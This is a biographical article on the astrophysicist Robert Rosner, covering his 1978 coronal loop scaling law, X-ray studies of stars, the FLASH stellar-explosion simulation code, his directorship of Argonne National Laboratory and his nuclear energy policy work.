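# Robert Rosner: astrophysicist, Argonne director and chair of the board that sets the Doomsday Clock

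## Training and early work on the atmospheres of the Sun and stars, 1969–1987

Robert Rosner (born 1947) is a theoretical physicist at the University of Chicago who has worked on the hot, magnetised gas of the Sun and stars and on FLASH, a computer code that simulates stellar explosions. Solar physicists know him for a 1978 formula that they still use. He directed Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Chicago, from 2005 to 2009, and later chaired the panel that sets the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. He is not Jonathan L. Rosner, a particle physicist at the same university.

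Robert Rosner was born in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, Germany, on June 26, 1947. The dates of his early career come from *Robert Rosner*, a record in the American Institute of Physics' Physics History Network. He earned a bachelor's degree in physics from Brandeis University in 1969 and a doctorate in physics from Harvard in 1976. David Layzer supervised his thesis, "Some Aspects of Magnetic Field Dynamics in Astrophysical Plasmas". The American Physical Society (APS) profile, *Robert Rosner*, also lists a postdoctoral fellowship at the Harvard College Observatory. Harvard made him an instructor in astronomy in 1977, an assistant professor in 1978 and an associate professor in 1983, when he was also a visiting professor at Berkeley. In 1986 he became a lecturer at Harvard and an astrophysicist at the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory. He became a professor at Chicago in 1987, although the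 record lists his Smithsonian post until 1990.

### The puzzle of the hot corona

Most of Rosner's scientific work has concerned fluids and plasmas, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Robert Rosner*. A plasma is a gas hot enough for electrons to separate from atoms, so it conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. Magnetohydrodynamics is the theory that treats a plasma as a conducting fluid and follows its motion and its magnetic field together, because each affects the other. When the gas moves across a magnetic field, it drives electric currents that change the field, and the field pushes back on the gas. Gas that conducts very well can move along magnetic field lines but hardly across them. Dense gas drags the field with it, but where the gas is thin, the field determines its shape.

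The corona, the thin outer atmosphere of the Sun, has a temperature of a million kelvin or more, while the visible surface below it is at about 5,800 kelvin. Heat does not flow on its own from a cooler body to a hotter one, so something else must heat the corona. The problem emerged around 1940, when Walter Grotrian and Bengt Edlén traced unexplained lines in the corona's light to atoms of familiar elements that had lost many of their electrons, which happens only at such temperatures. It remains unsolved after decades of research, according to *Coronal emission and structure* (2024). Whatever heats the corona must replace the energy it loses through conduction down to the surface, radiation, and gas that escapes as the solar wind.

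In 1973 an X-ray telescope aboard the American space station Skylab began photographing the Sun's corona, eventually taking 32,000 pictures. They showed coronal loops everywhere, which are arches of hot plasma held along magnetic field lines rooted in the Sun's surface. Many loops lasted much longer than they would have taken to cool, so something was replacing their heat about as fast as they lost it. Because gas cannot leave a closed loop sideways, the solar wind carries away none of its heat, which leaves two losses to balance against the unknown heating.

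### The loop law of 1978

In *Dynamics of the quiescent solar corona* (1978), Rosner, Wallace Tucker and Giuseppe Vaiana, who had worked on X-ray pictures of the Sun since the rocket flights of the 1960s, hypothesized that loops are the building blocks of the whole quiet corona and that each loop is in equilibrium. Heat and gas travel almost entirely along the magnetic field lines, so a loop can be modelled in one dimension, as a line from one footpoint to the other. By symmetry, only half of the line needs to be modelled.

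Take a thin slice of that line. In a steady state,

heating = radiation + net loss by conduction.

The radiative loss per unit volume is proportional to the square of the density, because the radiation comes from collisions between particles. At coronal temperatures it also falls slowly as the gas gets hotter, roughly as T^(−1/2). At a fixed pressure p the density is proportional to p/T, so the loss goes as p² × T^(−5/2), and the cool legs of a loop radiate much more strongly than its hot top. Conduction, by contrast, increases with temperature. Electrons carry heat at a rate proportional to T^(5/2) times the temperature gradient, so over a distance L the loss per unit volume is of the order of T^(7/2)/L².

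In equilibrium the two losses are comparable. Setting them equal gives T⁶ ∝ p²L², or T³ ∝ pL. The full calculation adds the number in front:

T_max ≈ 1,400 × (pL)^(1/3)

Here T_max is the temperature at the top of the loop in kelvin, p the pressure in dynes per square centimetre and L the half-length, from footpoint to apex, in centimetres.

Dai, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Generalized Coronal Loop Scaling Laws and Their Implication for Turbulence*, derive the result in a way that shows why it is so restrictive. They assume that no heat flows through the base of the loop or through its apex, where the temperature peaks, and integrate the energy equation once. If the heating is uniform, these two conditions allow only one heating rate, 3.5 times the rate at which the plasma at the apex radiates. Two sevenths of the heat released at the apex is therefore radiated there, and the other five sevenths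 flows down the legs to cooler, denser gas, which radiates it. A second integration brings in the loop's length, so the pressure and half-length together determine both the temperature and the heating rate.

Dai and colleagues get a constant of about 1,300, while Vasantharaju, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Long-lived coronal loops in solar active regions*, quote the 1978 law with 1,400. The values differ because Dai and colleagues use a heat conductivity of 1.73 × 10⁻⁶ in these units. With the rounder value of 10⁻⁶, their formula gives about 1,400.

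Consider a loop with a pressure of 1 dyn/cm², about a millionth of the air pressure at sea level, and a half-length of 5 × 10⁹ cm, or 50,000 km. The cube root of pressure times half-length is about 1,710, which gives a temperature of 2.4 million degrees at the top. The companion law for the heating rate, which Dai and colleagues give as 1.2 × 10⁵ × p^(7/6) × L^(−5/6), gives roughly a thousandth of an erg per cubic centimetre per second. Over the whole half-loop, that is about 5 million ergs a second for each square centimetre of cross-section, less than a ten-thousandth of what the same area of the solar surface below emits as light. The Sun therefore gives off far more energy than the loop needs, but it is difficult to explain how a little of that energy reaches the loop and turns into heat.

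The 1978 law is of limited help in identifying what heats a loop, because the balance of losses fixes the loop's temperature whatever the source of the heat. Rosner, Tucker and Vaiana did show that heat must enter a loop along most of its length, and they put the heating theories of the day into a common form so that others could compare them with the model. Later theorists varied the assumptions one at a time, letting the heating fade with height, letting the loop widen, or making it tall enough for gravity to thin the gas towards the top. Dai and colleagues judged that uneven heating and widening make only marginal changes as long as ordinary collisions between particles govern conduction. This makes the law more robust, but it also makes the heating mechanism harder to infer from a loop's temperature.

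The original assumptions were strict: a symmetrical loop of constant width, uniform heating and pressure, almost no heat flow through the base, and no change with time. Uniform pressure requires a loop much lower than the height over which gravity would thin its gas. The model also predicted too little emission from plasma below about 100,000 degrees, and Dai and colleagues explore turbulence within the loop as one possible remedy. Craig and colleagues independently reached equivalent laws in the same year as Rosner's group.

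### Loops that are too dense

Since pressure is proportional to density times temperature, the law can also be written T² ∝ nL, where n is the density. An observer can therefore predict a static loop's density from its temperature T and length L. For about two decades the predictions looked right. Klimchuk (2009), in *Coronal Loop Models and Those Annoying Observations!*, recalls that the loops visible in X-rays, hotter than 2 million degrees, were long-lived and fitted the static laws, so steady heating was the obvious explanation.

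Then SOHO and TRACE, two spacecraft with ultraviolet telescopes, observed cooler loops. Most of these, at about a million degrees, were denser than a static loop can be. Klimchuk's test compares how long a loop would take to cool by radiation with how long it would take by conduction. The ratio is proportional to T⁴/(n²L²), the square of the quantity that the 1978 law holds constant, and should be near one in a static loop. Across a large sample, the hottest loops were above that value and the warm ones well below it. The density estimates were minimums because they assumed that plasma fills the whole visible width of a loop. Any empty space inside would mean higher densities, which would put the warm loops further from equilibrium but bring the hot ones closer to it.

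Klimchuk's explanation is that a loop is a bundle of strands too thin for telescopes to separate, each heated at a different moment by a short burst called a nanoflare. A strand starts hot and nearly empty. Conduction carries heat down to the dense gas at its feet, which expands upwards and fills it. The strand then cools by radiation, and its temperature drops faster than its gas drains away, so when it reaches a million degrees it holds more gas than it would in equilibrium. Each strand cools quickly, but a bundle of strands heated at random times can shine steadily for much longer. Klimchuk also simulated a rival explanation, a single loop with steady heating concentrated near its feet. That loop stayed visible for only about 1,000 seconds, a quarter to half as long as it should have, and was bright in the wrong places.

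Vasantharaju and colleagues used the Solar Orbiter spacecraft to study two loops that looked steady but were too dense for steady loops under the 1978 law. One lasted more than two hours and the other more than 50 minutes, compared with a typical cooling time of 20 to 30 minutes, and neither changed much in brightness. For a million-degree loop, the law predicts between 1.1 × 10⁸ and 6.6 × 10⁸ electrons per cubic centimetre over the range of lengths they considered. They measured 1.5 × 10⁹ in one loop and 2.9 × 10⁹ in the other, more than twice and more than four times the highest prediction. The density measurements used a single band of wavelengths and assumed that all the plasma was at a million degrees. Vasantharaju and colleagues infer that the heating is either constant or very frequent, but they could not confirm any particular mechanism.

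The law is still used as a reference point. *How the Solar Dynamics Observatory Revolutionized our Physical Understanding of the Sun* (2025) credits it with predicting thermal energies to within a factor of about two, from 10²⁹ to 10³² ergs. The law is also part of synthesizAR, a software package for modelling the corona. Banović, Van Doorsselaere and colleagues (2026) start from it in *Connecting coronal loop scaling laws and kink wave heating*, though they acknowledge that it has matched observations "with varying success". They replace the uniform heating of 1978 with heat from kink waves, which make a loop sway from side to side and die away in turbulence, and calculate how much wave energy a loop needs. To keep a loop at a million degrees, the plasma near the top would have to sway at up to about 35 kilometres a second, which observers can check. Their simulated loops did not always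 settle into equilibrium, and they call for more work to determine how much of the corona's heat comes from such waves.

### X-rays from other stars

With the Einstein Observatory, an X-ray telescope that NASA launched in 1978, the Harvard and Smithsonian group could compare the Sun's corona with those of hundreds of other stars. Rosner was one of many people who worked on the observatory's survey of stars. Vaiana's *Stellar coronae* lists him with five colleagues at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, as part of a larger programme under Riccardo Giacconi. The paper draws on lectures that Vaiana and Rosner had given together at Erice in Italy.

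The standard theory at the time was that churning gas below a star's surface makes sound waves, which travel upwards and heat the corona. *Stellar Coronae from Einstein* notes that solar observations had already made this theory look inadequate. The survey added to the evidence against it. Einstein detected X-rays from hot stars of classes O, B and A, contrary to most predictions. Cool stars of the same spectral type and luminosity class differed in X-ray output by a factor of up to 300. Sound waves could not easily explain that difference, because stars of one class have similar surface temperatures and gravity and should churn in similar ways.

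Rotation was the best candidate for the missing ingredient. In 1981 Roberto Pallavicini, with Rosner among his co-authors, compared the X-ray luminosity of cool stars, from spectral class G (the Sun's) to the small red stars of class M, with their speed of rotation. Spectra yield only the part of that speed directed along the line of sight, written v sin i. The fitted relation was

X-ray luminosity ∝ (v sin i)^(1.9 ± 0.5)

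A star that spins twice as fast as another is nearly four times as bright in X-rays, whatever its total light output. This pointed to magnetism, because a star's rotation acts on the moving gas inside it to drive the dynamo that generates its magnetic field, and that field heats and confines the corona.

Later work upheld the link with rotation but not the single power law. *The coronal rotation-activity relations in late-type stars* (1983) reported that X-ray brightness per unit of surface was proportional to rotation rate in G and K dwarfs with periods under about ten days, while slower rotators fell about a hundred times below that relation. For *The Relation between X-Ray Emission and Rotation in Late-Type Stars* (1989), Fleming, Gioia and Maccacaro used 128 stars that Einstein had detected by chance while observing other targets. The exponent for these stars seemed to be close to 1 rather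 than 2, according to *An update on xray emission from stars* (1989).

Astronomers now distinguish slower rotators, whose X-ray luminosity rises steeply with rotation rate, from faster ones, whose X-ray luminosity stays at a constant fraction of the star's total light. The threshold between them depends on the star's mass. The slope of a single line fitted to both groups depends on how many stars of each kind are in the sample, and a sample selected by X-ray emission is likely to have a high proportion of fast, bright rotators. That may well be why the 1989 exponent was lower.

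In July 2026, Bennedik, Stelzer and colleagues again applied the 1978 loop law to a survey of stars. Their paper, *The X-ray catalogue of FGK stars within 10 pc*, covers the 60 dwarf stars of classes F, G and K within about 33 light years of the Sun. Stars with brighter coronas have hotter ones, and the temperature rises as a small power of the X-ray brightness per unit of surface area. The loop law can be used to predict that power. If a star's corona consists of loops of half-length L that cover a fraction f of its surface, substituting p ∝ T³/L into the formula for X-ray emission gives a temperature proportional to (brightness × L/f) raised to a power between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on how the plasma radiates. Bennedik and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude argument. Data from the XMM-Newton satellite gave 0.29 for the full sample and 0.33 without the double stars that the telescope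 could not separate. Data from a second instrument, eROSITA, gave 0.24 and 0.19, below the predicted range, and they attribute the difference to the detectors.

The small scatter implies that L/f, the ratio of loop length to the fraction of the surface under loops, is much the same from star to star, which nobody had a reason to expect. One of the four exceptions, 61 Cygni B, is so hot for its brightness that L/f would have to be four to seven times the usual value. It flares often and strongly, and active stars tend to have more of their surface under loops, so Bennedik and colleagues think its loops must be unusually long, though they do not know why.

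## Simulating stellar explosions at the University of Chicago, 1987–2005

Rosner's coronal loop law describes gas that loses heat as fast as it gains it. At Chicago he came to work on stellar explosions, in which nuclear reactions heat part of a star much faster than it can cool. He joined the university's Enrico Fermi Institute as a professor in 1987 and chaired the Department of Astronomy and Astrophysics from 1991 to 1997. According to the Physics History Network, he then directed the new Center for Astrophysical Thermonuclear Flashes, or Flash Center, until 2002, when he became chief scientist at Argonne.

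### Why a weapons programme paid for astrophysics

The US Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, funded the Flash Center. After the government decided to end nuclear testing, the department had to rely on computer simulation to certify that the weapons were safe and reliable. It had the world's most powerful computer and was building two faster ones, but it lacked some of the skills and techniques needed to use them for these simulations. AIP's *DOE Announces Supercomputer Partnerships with Universities* (1997) describes the department's response, a ten-year, $250 million programme that gave five universities about a tenth of the time on its three most powerful machines.

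The universities worked on unclassified problems. Caltech, which won one of the other contracts, announced that the universities would take no part in research on nuclear weapons. Exploding stars suited the programme because they share a good deal of physics with a bomb, including shock waves, nuclear burning and the mixing of fluids of different densities. Astrophysicists could publish methods that weapons scientists could learn from. The department also wanted recruits. When its weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), renewed the five contracts in January 2003, the agency's acting head called such collaborations "a key means of recruiting the next generation of scientists and engineers" for the laboratories. Each renewal was worth $22 million over five years, and the department had originally chosen the five centres from almost 50 proposals (NNSA 2003). By the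 time of the renewal, Rosner was no longer the Flash Center's director.

### Three kinds of stellar flash

The centre studied X-ray bursts, novae and type Ia supernovae. All three begin with a compact stellar remnant pulling gas from a companion star. In an ordinary star, gas that heats up expands and cools, which restrains the burning. In a compact remnant, most of the pressure comes from densely packed electrons and hardly depends on temperature. The burning fuel therefore gets hotter without expanding much, which makes it burn faster.

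*On Validating an Astrophysical Simulation Code* (Calder, Fryxell and colleagues, 2002) explains how the outcome of the burning depends on gravity. An X-ray burst starts at the bottom of a layer of hydrogen or helium, 10 to 100 metres thick, on a neutron star. The burning releases 1 to 5 percent of the energy needed to lift the layer off the star, so the ash stays on the star. A nova starts in a layer of hydrogen-rich gas about 10 kilometres deep on a white dwarf, where gravity is weaker. The burning releases about 100 times the energy needed to lift the layer off, and the layer swells until it engulfs the white dwarf's companion star.

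In a type Ia supernova, carbon ignites in the core of a white dwarf. Astronomers use these explosions to measure distances across the universe, but theorists did not know how the burning spreads. A burning front that always travels slower than sound could not account for both the speed and the composition of the debris, and neither could one that always travels faster.

### How FLASH works

Frank Timmes recalls in *FLASH-X* that he, Kevin Olson and Bruce Fryxell put together a first rough version of FLASH in late 1998. Olson contributed the software for the grid, Fryxell the fluid solver, and Timmes the nuclear reactions and the properties of stellar matter. Paul Ricker and Mike Zingale soon added gravity and graphics. Timmes does not mention Rosner in this account. *Flash* (2000), the 62-page paper that introduced the code, lists Fryxell first and Rosner eighth, but Rosner was the first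 author of an overview for a wider scientific audience, *Flash code* (Rosner, Calder and colleagues, 2000). He directed the centre and helped to present its work, while others wrote the core of the program.

The Flash Center's *FLASH User's Guide* (1999) sets out the method. FLASH divides space into cells and stores the density, velocity and energy of the gas in each, along with the proportions of different atomic nuclei. It then moves forward in short steps of time, solving three equations:

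- mass: ∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0
- momentum: ∂(ρv)/∂t + ∇·(ρvv) + ∇P = ρg
- energy: ∂(ρE)/∂t + ∇·[(ρE + P)v] = ρv·g

Here ρ is density, v velocity, P pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity and E the thermal plus kinetic energy per unit mass. The first equation means that the mass in a cell changes only when matter crosses the cell's faces. Gravity and pressure differences also change the momentum, and the work done by gravity and pressure also changes the energy. The equations leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.

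To calculate how much crosses the face between two cells, FLASH treats the gas in them as if a membrane had separated the two sides and then vanished, a problem with a known exact solution. FLASH fits a curve to the conditions inside each cell, where the basic method assumes they are uniform, and this keeps a shock wave only one or two cells wide. It then calculates the new pressure. For a simple gas this takes a short formula, but for the matter inside a white dwarf FLASH looks up values in a table that covers electrons and their antiparticles, and adds the pressure of nuclei and radiation.

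Nuclear burning is a separate calculation in each cell. When helium and carbon fuse into oxygen, for example, the reaction proceeds at a rate

R × Y(helium) × Y(carbon)

where Y is the abundance of each nucleus and R rises steeply with temperature. FLASH subtracts that amount from the helium and the carbon and adds it to the oxygen. It does the same for every other reaction among 13 kinds of nuclei, from helium to nickel, and adds the energy released to the gas, less what escapes as neutrinos. The hotter gas then pushes harder on its neighbours in the next step. Much larger sets of reactions give an energy release within about 30% of this one, as Calder and colleagues note, at a far higher cost in computing time.

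### What the grid saves

A burning front is thin and a star is large, so cells small enough for the front would be wasted on most of the star. FLASH therefore groups its cells into blocks, typically eight cells along each side, and looks for sharp changes within each block. In one dimension, for a quantity u such as density, with values u₁, u₂ and u₃ in three neighbouring cells, the test is roughly

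|u₃ − 2u₂ + u₁| / (|u₃ − u₂| + |u₂ − u₁|)

The result is zero for values that rise steadily, such as 1, 2, 3, and 9/9, or 1, for values that jump, such as 1, 1, 10. If the highest result in a block exceeds 0.8, FLASH splits the block in half along every dimension, giving four smaller blocks in two dimensions or eight in three. If the highest result falls below 0.2, FLASH merges the smaller blocks again. Neighbouring blocks may differ by at most one level of refinement.

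For example, a front might run straight down through the second column of a square of 4 × 4 blocks. Halving the cell width twice over the whole square would produce 256 blocks, or 16,384 cells. FLASH could instead split each block in the second column into four, then split again only the smaller blocks that contain the front. If those border the third column, the blocks in that column must also split once to satisfy the rule about neighbours. The square would then have 8 blocks of the original size, 24 of the middle size and 32 of the smallest. These 64 blocks contain 4,096 cells, a quarter as many for the same detail at the front.

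The saving grows with each further level of refinement. In *High-Performance Reactive Fluid Flow Simulations Using Adaptive Mesh Refinement* (2000), Calder, Curtis and colleagues, including Rosner, simulated a detonation moving through carbon in a strip 12.8 centimetres wide and 256 centimetres long. A uniform grid of cells an eighth of a millimetre across would have needed 21 million cells, but the adaptive grid used about 2 million. For a three-dimensional column, they put the numbers at 21 billion and 512 million, a saving of a factor of 40. Without the adaptive grid, the three-dimensional calculation would have taken three years on all of ASCI Red, one of the weapons programme's supercomputers, even if the machine had had enough memory. According to a publication list at UCO/Lick, the University of California's observatories, the paper won a Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing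 in a special category.

Simulating a whole supernova in full detail was not yet possible. Its burning front can be less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, while the star is about 10,000 kilometres across. Covering that range would require halving the grid cells about 47 times, whereas the detonation runs used at most eight levels of refinement. Calder, Curtis and colleagues concluded that a simulation of the whole star would need a simplified formula for the front, which detailed runs of small regions could help to calibrate.

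### Testing the code against experiments

Argonne National Laboratory's biography, *Robert Rosner, Ph.D*, lists testing simulations against laboratory experiments among his main interests. He was fourth of 18 authors on the centre's 2002 validation study. In it, Calder and colleagues borrow a distinction from engineers between verification, which checks that a code is "solving the equations right", and validation, which checks that it is "solving the right equations". They compared FLASH with two fluid experiments.

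In the first, physicists fired ten beams of the Omega laser at the University of Rochester at a target less than two millimetres long. The beams drove a shock wave through successive layers of copper, plastic and light foam, which were meant to imitate those of a massive star whose core has collapsed. The copper had a rippled surface, with crests 200 micrometres apart, and the ripples grew into spikes as the shock crossed it. X-ray images showed spikes 330 micrometres long after 39.9 billionths of a second and 554 micrometres long after 66.0, each with an uncertainty of 25 micrometres. The spikes in the FLASH simulation matched both lengths within that margin.

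The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team had chosen the compressibility of the simulated materials so that the shock would travel at about the observed speed. The simulation was two-dimensional and left out the walls of the tube around the target, and the copper in the real targets was about 20% thicker than in the model. Finer grids also produced ever smaller eddies, which the X-ray images were too blurred to confirm or rule out. Calder and colleagues did not consider the match a complete validation.

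The second experiment seems simpler. A heavy fluid rests on a light one, and the slightest ripple between them grows, with spikes of heavy fluid sinking and bubbles of light fluid rising. This is the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. After a time t, the bubbles or spikes should have travelled a distance

h = α × A × g × t²

where g is the acceleration and A the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. The number α measures how fast the fluids mix. Experimenters had accelerated a sealed container at about 68 times Earth's gravity and found an α of 0.052 for the bubbles and 0.058 for the spikes. FLASH gave 0.024 and 0.030. Under the same conditions, then, its bubbles would rise less than half as far as the real ones.

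Calder and colleagues could not tell whether the simulation or the experiment was at fault. Nobody had measured the initial ripples in the container well, and stray long ones could have sped up the growth. But the simulation was almost certainly too coarse. Tests with a single ripple showed that FLASH needs about 25 cells per wavelength for a reasonable growth rate, while most ripples in the coarser of the two main runs spanned only two to four. Doubling the resolution brought the result somewhat closer to the experiment, but more cells do not always help. In the single-ripple tests, the finest grid did not produce the longest spike, because smaller cells allow smaller eddies, which can slow the spike.

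The disagreement matters for supernovae because the same instability acts on a burning front inside a white dwarf. Hot, light ash lies beneath cold, heavy fuel, and as they mix, the front wrinkles. This increases its surface area, so it burns more fuel. An error in the mixing rate could therefore cause an error in the explosion's power.

Even a perfect match with the laboratory experiments would not show that FLASH simulates stars accurately. The Reynolds number, which measures how little viscosity restrains a flow, exceeds a billion inside stars but approaches 100,000 at best in laser experiments of this kind. Adding viscosity to FLASH might improve its match with the experiments but would help little with stars, where viscosity has almost no effect. The two experiments also tested only the fluid solver, without nuclear burning, the star's own gravity or the equation of state for stellar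 matter. Astronomers cannot make up for these limits by observation, because they see the light of an explosion but not its ignition. Calder and colleagues conclude that such tests can prove a code wrong but never right. Passing many of them gives grounds for more confidence.

### How novae dredge up heavy elements

Rosner's own scientific contribution is clearest in the work on novae. Carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and neon can make up 30% or more of the gas that some novae eject. Burning hydrogen cannot produce that much, so the material must come from the white dwarf below, which is largely carbon and oxygen. The leading explanation had been that churning gas in the hydrogen layer pulls material up from the white dwarf's surface, but in other groups' simulations this effect shrank as the grid became finer.

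In *On the C/O Enrichment of Novae Ejecta* (2001), Rosner, Alexakis and colleagues proposed a mechanism from oceanography for this enrichment. Wind over the sea amplifies waves that travel at the same speed as the wind at some height above the water, until they break and throw up spray. On a white dwarf, the hydrogen layer would act as the wind and the denser carbon and oxygen as the sea. The team estimated that churning gas above the waves could carry up enough spray in roughly ten years, well within the approximately 1,000 years between the start of the churning and the explosion.

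Alexakis, Calder and colleagues (2004), in *On Heavy Element Enrichment in Classical Novae*, with Rosner again among the authors, used FLASH to simulate the waves. In two dimensions the waves did break, and the mixing levelled off within seconds at

mass mixed per unit area ≈ 0.6 × ρU²/g

where ρ is the density of the white dwarf's surface layer and U the speed of the wind. Twice the wind speed therefore mixes in four times as much material. The thickness of the layer in which the wind picks up speed made no difference to the total over the range they tried.

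When they put this result into a model of a whole nova, the churning region never reached the surface of the white dwarf. It therefore could not raise waves there, as the 2001 version of the idea required, and the outcome was a slow nova with little enrichment. The mechanism worked only if a wind had blown while the hydrogen was still accumulating, before the churning began. In their most enriched model, material from the white dwarf made up about 25% of the layer, close to what astronomers see in some novae, and the burning peaked over about three minutes instead of an hour.

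Alexakis and colleagues assumed that 25% figure, however, and then calculated that a wind blowing over the whole star at 0.4 times the speed of sound would mix in that much material. Nobody knew how fast such winds blow, and breaking waves may behave differently in three dimensions. The work made wave-breaking a plausible source of the heavy elements but did not establish that it happens.

### FLASH after Rosner's directorship

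Rosner wanted outsiders to use the code. "We want this to be a community code", he told Spaceflight Now, which reported nearly 200 requests for it in *Simulating cosmic explosions*. A major revision in 2002 added magnetohydrodynamics, the subject of Rosner's early research, according to a history of the code by Lee, who later wrote new fluid solvers for it. In 2004 the Energy Department granted the centre 2.7 million processor hours to simulate a supernova, more than five times its usual annual use, the University of Chicago Magazine reported in *Super-size simulation* (2004).

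Other researchers have since applied FLASH to collapsing stars, galaxies and the gas between the stars. *Dynamics in a stellar convective layer and at its boundary* (2021) includes it among five well-established codes for studying convection in stars. Researchers also use FLASH to simulate the kind of laser experiment that was once used to test it. In *Code-to-Code Comparison and Validation*, Orban, Fatenejad and Lamb (2020) simulated a jet of plasma produced by a laser. Their results resembled both the measured electron densities and the output of HYDRA, a code from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

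FLASH is now in its fourth version and remains publicly available. Petros Tzeferacos took over the Flash Center in 2018, according to the center's *News about FLASH*, and its website is now at the University of Rochester. A separate successor, Flash-X, followed in 2022. Timmes describes it as a new framework that includes some of FLASH's solvers and is designed for computers that combine different kinds of processors.

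## Directing Argonne and assessing nuclear power, from 2002

Rosner left the Flash Center in 2002 to become chief scientist at Argonne, one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The government owns these laboratories and pays for most of their work, but contractors manage nearly all of them and employ the staff. The University of Chicago has managed Argonne since 1946. Visiting scientists use machines there that few universities could afford, such as the Advanced Photon Source, which produces intense X-rays. The director's power has limits because Congress sets the department's budget each year and the department decides which large machines to build or close.

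Rosner was also associate director for physical, biological and computing sciences, and he helped write the laboratory's 20-year plan. He became director on April 18, 2005, when Argonne had about 2,700 employees and an annual budget of $475 million. He expected his biggest challenge to be carrying out the plan on a tight budget, according to Physics Today's *Argonne Finds New Director In-House* (2005). He was also the founding chair of the department's National Laboratory Directors' Council from 2007 to 2009, according to his University of Chicago biography.

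*Argonne Chief Robert Rosner Sees National Labs as an Engine* (Laff, 2006) reports a lecture in which Rosner explained what national laboratories are for. He argued that companies avoid costly research that brings no quick profit, and that university scientists depend on grants that last two or three years. A national laboratory can plan five to ten years ahead and put large teams from several disciplines on one problem. His model was Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. AT&T could afford Bell Labs because the company was a regulated monopoly.

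### A contest with one bidder

The university had run Argonne for almost 60 years without having to compete for the contract. In 2003 the department announced open competitions to manage its laboratories, and the university began a multimillion-dollar effort to keep Argonne, according to Yoe (2006) in *Argonne Almanac*. Photonics Media reported in *UChicago Inks $2.5B Deal to Retain Argonne Control* (2006) that nobody else bid.

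UChicago Argonne, LLC, a company that the university owns outright, won the contract, with Rosner as the company's president. The Department of Energy (2006) valued the five-year contract at $2.5 billion. Nearly all of that was for running the laboratory, and the company's fee could not exceed $5.3 million a year. Two engineering firms joined to manage business and nuclear operations, and the company and its partners promised $15.5 million, mainly for joint appointments and scientific institutes. Good performance could extend the contract to 20 years, and the company kept it that long. In July 2026 the department renewed it for another five years, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*.

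### What Argonne gained and lost

Computing was the clearest success of these years. In 2004, while Rosner was the associate director responsible for computing, the department chose a joint proposal from Argonne and two other laboratories to build supercomputers for open science. Argonne's share became the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, founded in 2006. By June 2008 its IBM machine, Intrepid, was the third fastest computer in the world and the fastest for open science, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne’s supercomputer named world’s fastest for open science, third overall* (2008). It ran at 450 trillion calculations a second on the test used for the ranking. That year 20 projects shared 111 million hours of computing time, on subjects from Parkinson's disease to plasma turbulence. The average share was about twice what the Flash Center received for its supernova simulation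 in 2004, although hours on different machines are not equivalent.

Argonne also needed a building for its computer scientists. Under Rosner, it arranged for a private trust to build one on land leased from the department, with money from bonds issued by the state of Illinois. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *New Theory and Computing Sciences Building to be Constructed at Argonne* estimated that this would save the government more than $10 million over the building's life.

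When Rosner became director, the machine Argonne most wanted to host was a $1.1 billion accelerator for making and studying rare isotopes, which are unstable atomic nuclei with unusual proportions of protons and neutrons. Physicists need an accelerator because many of these nuclei exist only briefly inside exploding stars. The Department of Energy cancelled the project in 2006 as too expensive and partly redundant, then invited bids for a version at half the price. Argonne competed against Michigan State University and lost.

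In December 2008, Michigan State won the contest to host the Department of Energy's rare isotope beam lab. The department judged that both applicants understood the major issues very well, but that Michigan State had the strongest realistic budget (*Fact Sheet*, 2008). The university also promised $94 million of local money towards the project, which was expected to cost $550 million, according to Physics Today's *Michigan State wins contest to host DOE’s rare isotope beam lab* (2009). The department acknowledged that this offer influenced its choice.

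Argonne lost an existing machine in the same year, the Intense Pulsed Neutron Source, which fired neutrons at materials to find out how their atoms were arranged from the way the neutrons scattered. The spending bill that Congress passed in December 2007 cut Argonne's budget by $39 million, or 7%, from the previous year. The department ordered the neutron source to close a year early, and 44 people lost their jobs, according to Physics Today's *Experiments, jobs cut at DOE labs* (2008). Rosner announced the closure on January 3, 2008, with immediate effect. In a memo quoted by Argonne National Laboratory (2008), he told staff that he had expected the source to close within a few years, but that it was closing so suddenly because of the spending bill. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, planned larger cuts of 200 positions, more than a tenth of its workforce.

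### From running a laboratory to studying energy

Rosner was already arguing for nuclear power as director. In a 2007 television interview quoted by the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes (2007), he called it "at some level unavoidable" as a source of electricity 30 or 40 years ahead. A year later, in his slides for an industry meeting, *Comments on research for sustaining the nuclear renaissance*, Rosner (2008) acknowledged that the promised revival in the United States had not yet happened.

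Eric Isaacs succeeded him at Argonne on May 1, 2009. Rosner spent 2009–2010 in a visiting post at Stanford's arms control centre, then became the founding director of the Energy Policy Institute at Chicago. With Steven Miller, a specialist in international security, he also directed the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Global Nuclear Future Initiative, which studied how nuclear power could spread to more countries without increasing the risk of accidents or weapons proliferation. In a 2011 report for the Academy, he and Stephen Goldberg of Argonne concluded that the future market for reactors would depend mainly on who wanted to invest, and where.

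The Fukushima accident in March 2011 made reactor safety urgent again. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled the backup generators that powered the cooling pumps, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Rosner, Lordan and Goldberg wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about passive safety, the use of natural processes to cool a reactor in an emergency. For example, water can flow down from a tank by gravity, or circulate because hot water rises and cold water sinks. Rosner also wrote for the *Bulletin* with Fields on energy economics.

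### The 2011 study of small reactors

Rosner and Goldberg (2011) combined these interests in *Small Modular Reactors*. A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, compared with 1,000 or more for a conventional one, and much of it is built in a factory. The Department of Energy requested the study and paid for it through Argonne. Joseph Hezir contributed to the text, and Geoffrey Rothwell, a Stanford economist, supplied the core analysis. Companies that hoped to sell such reactors were among the reviewers and also the main source of cost information, little of which was public.

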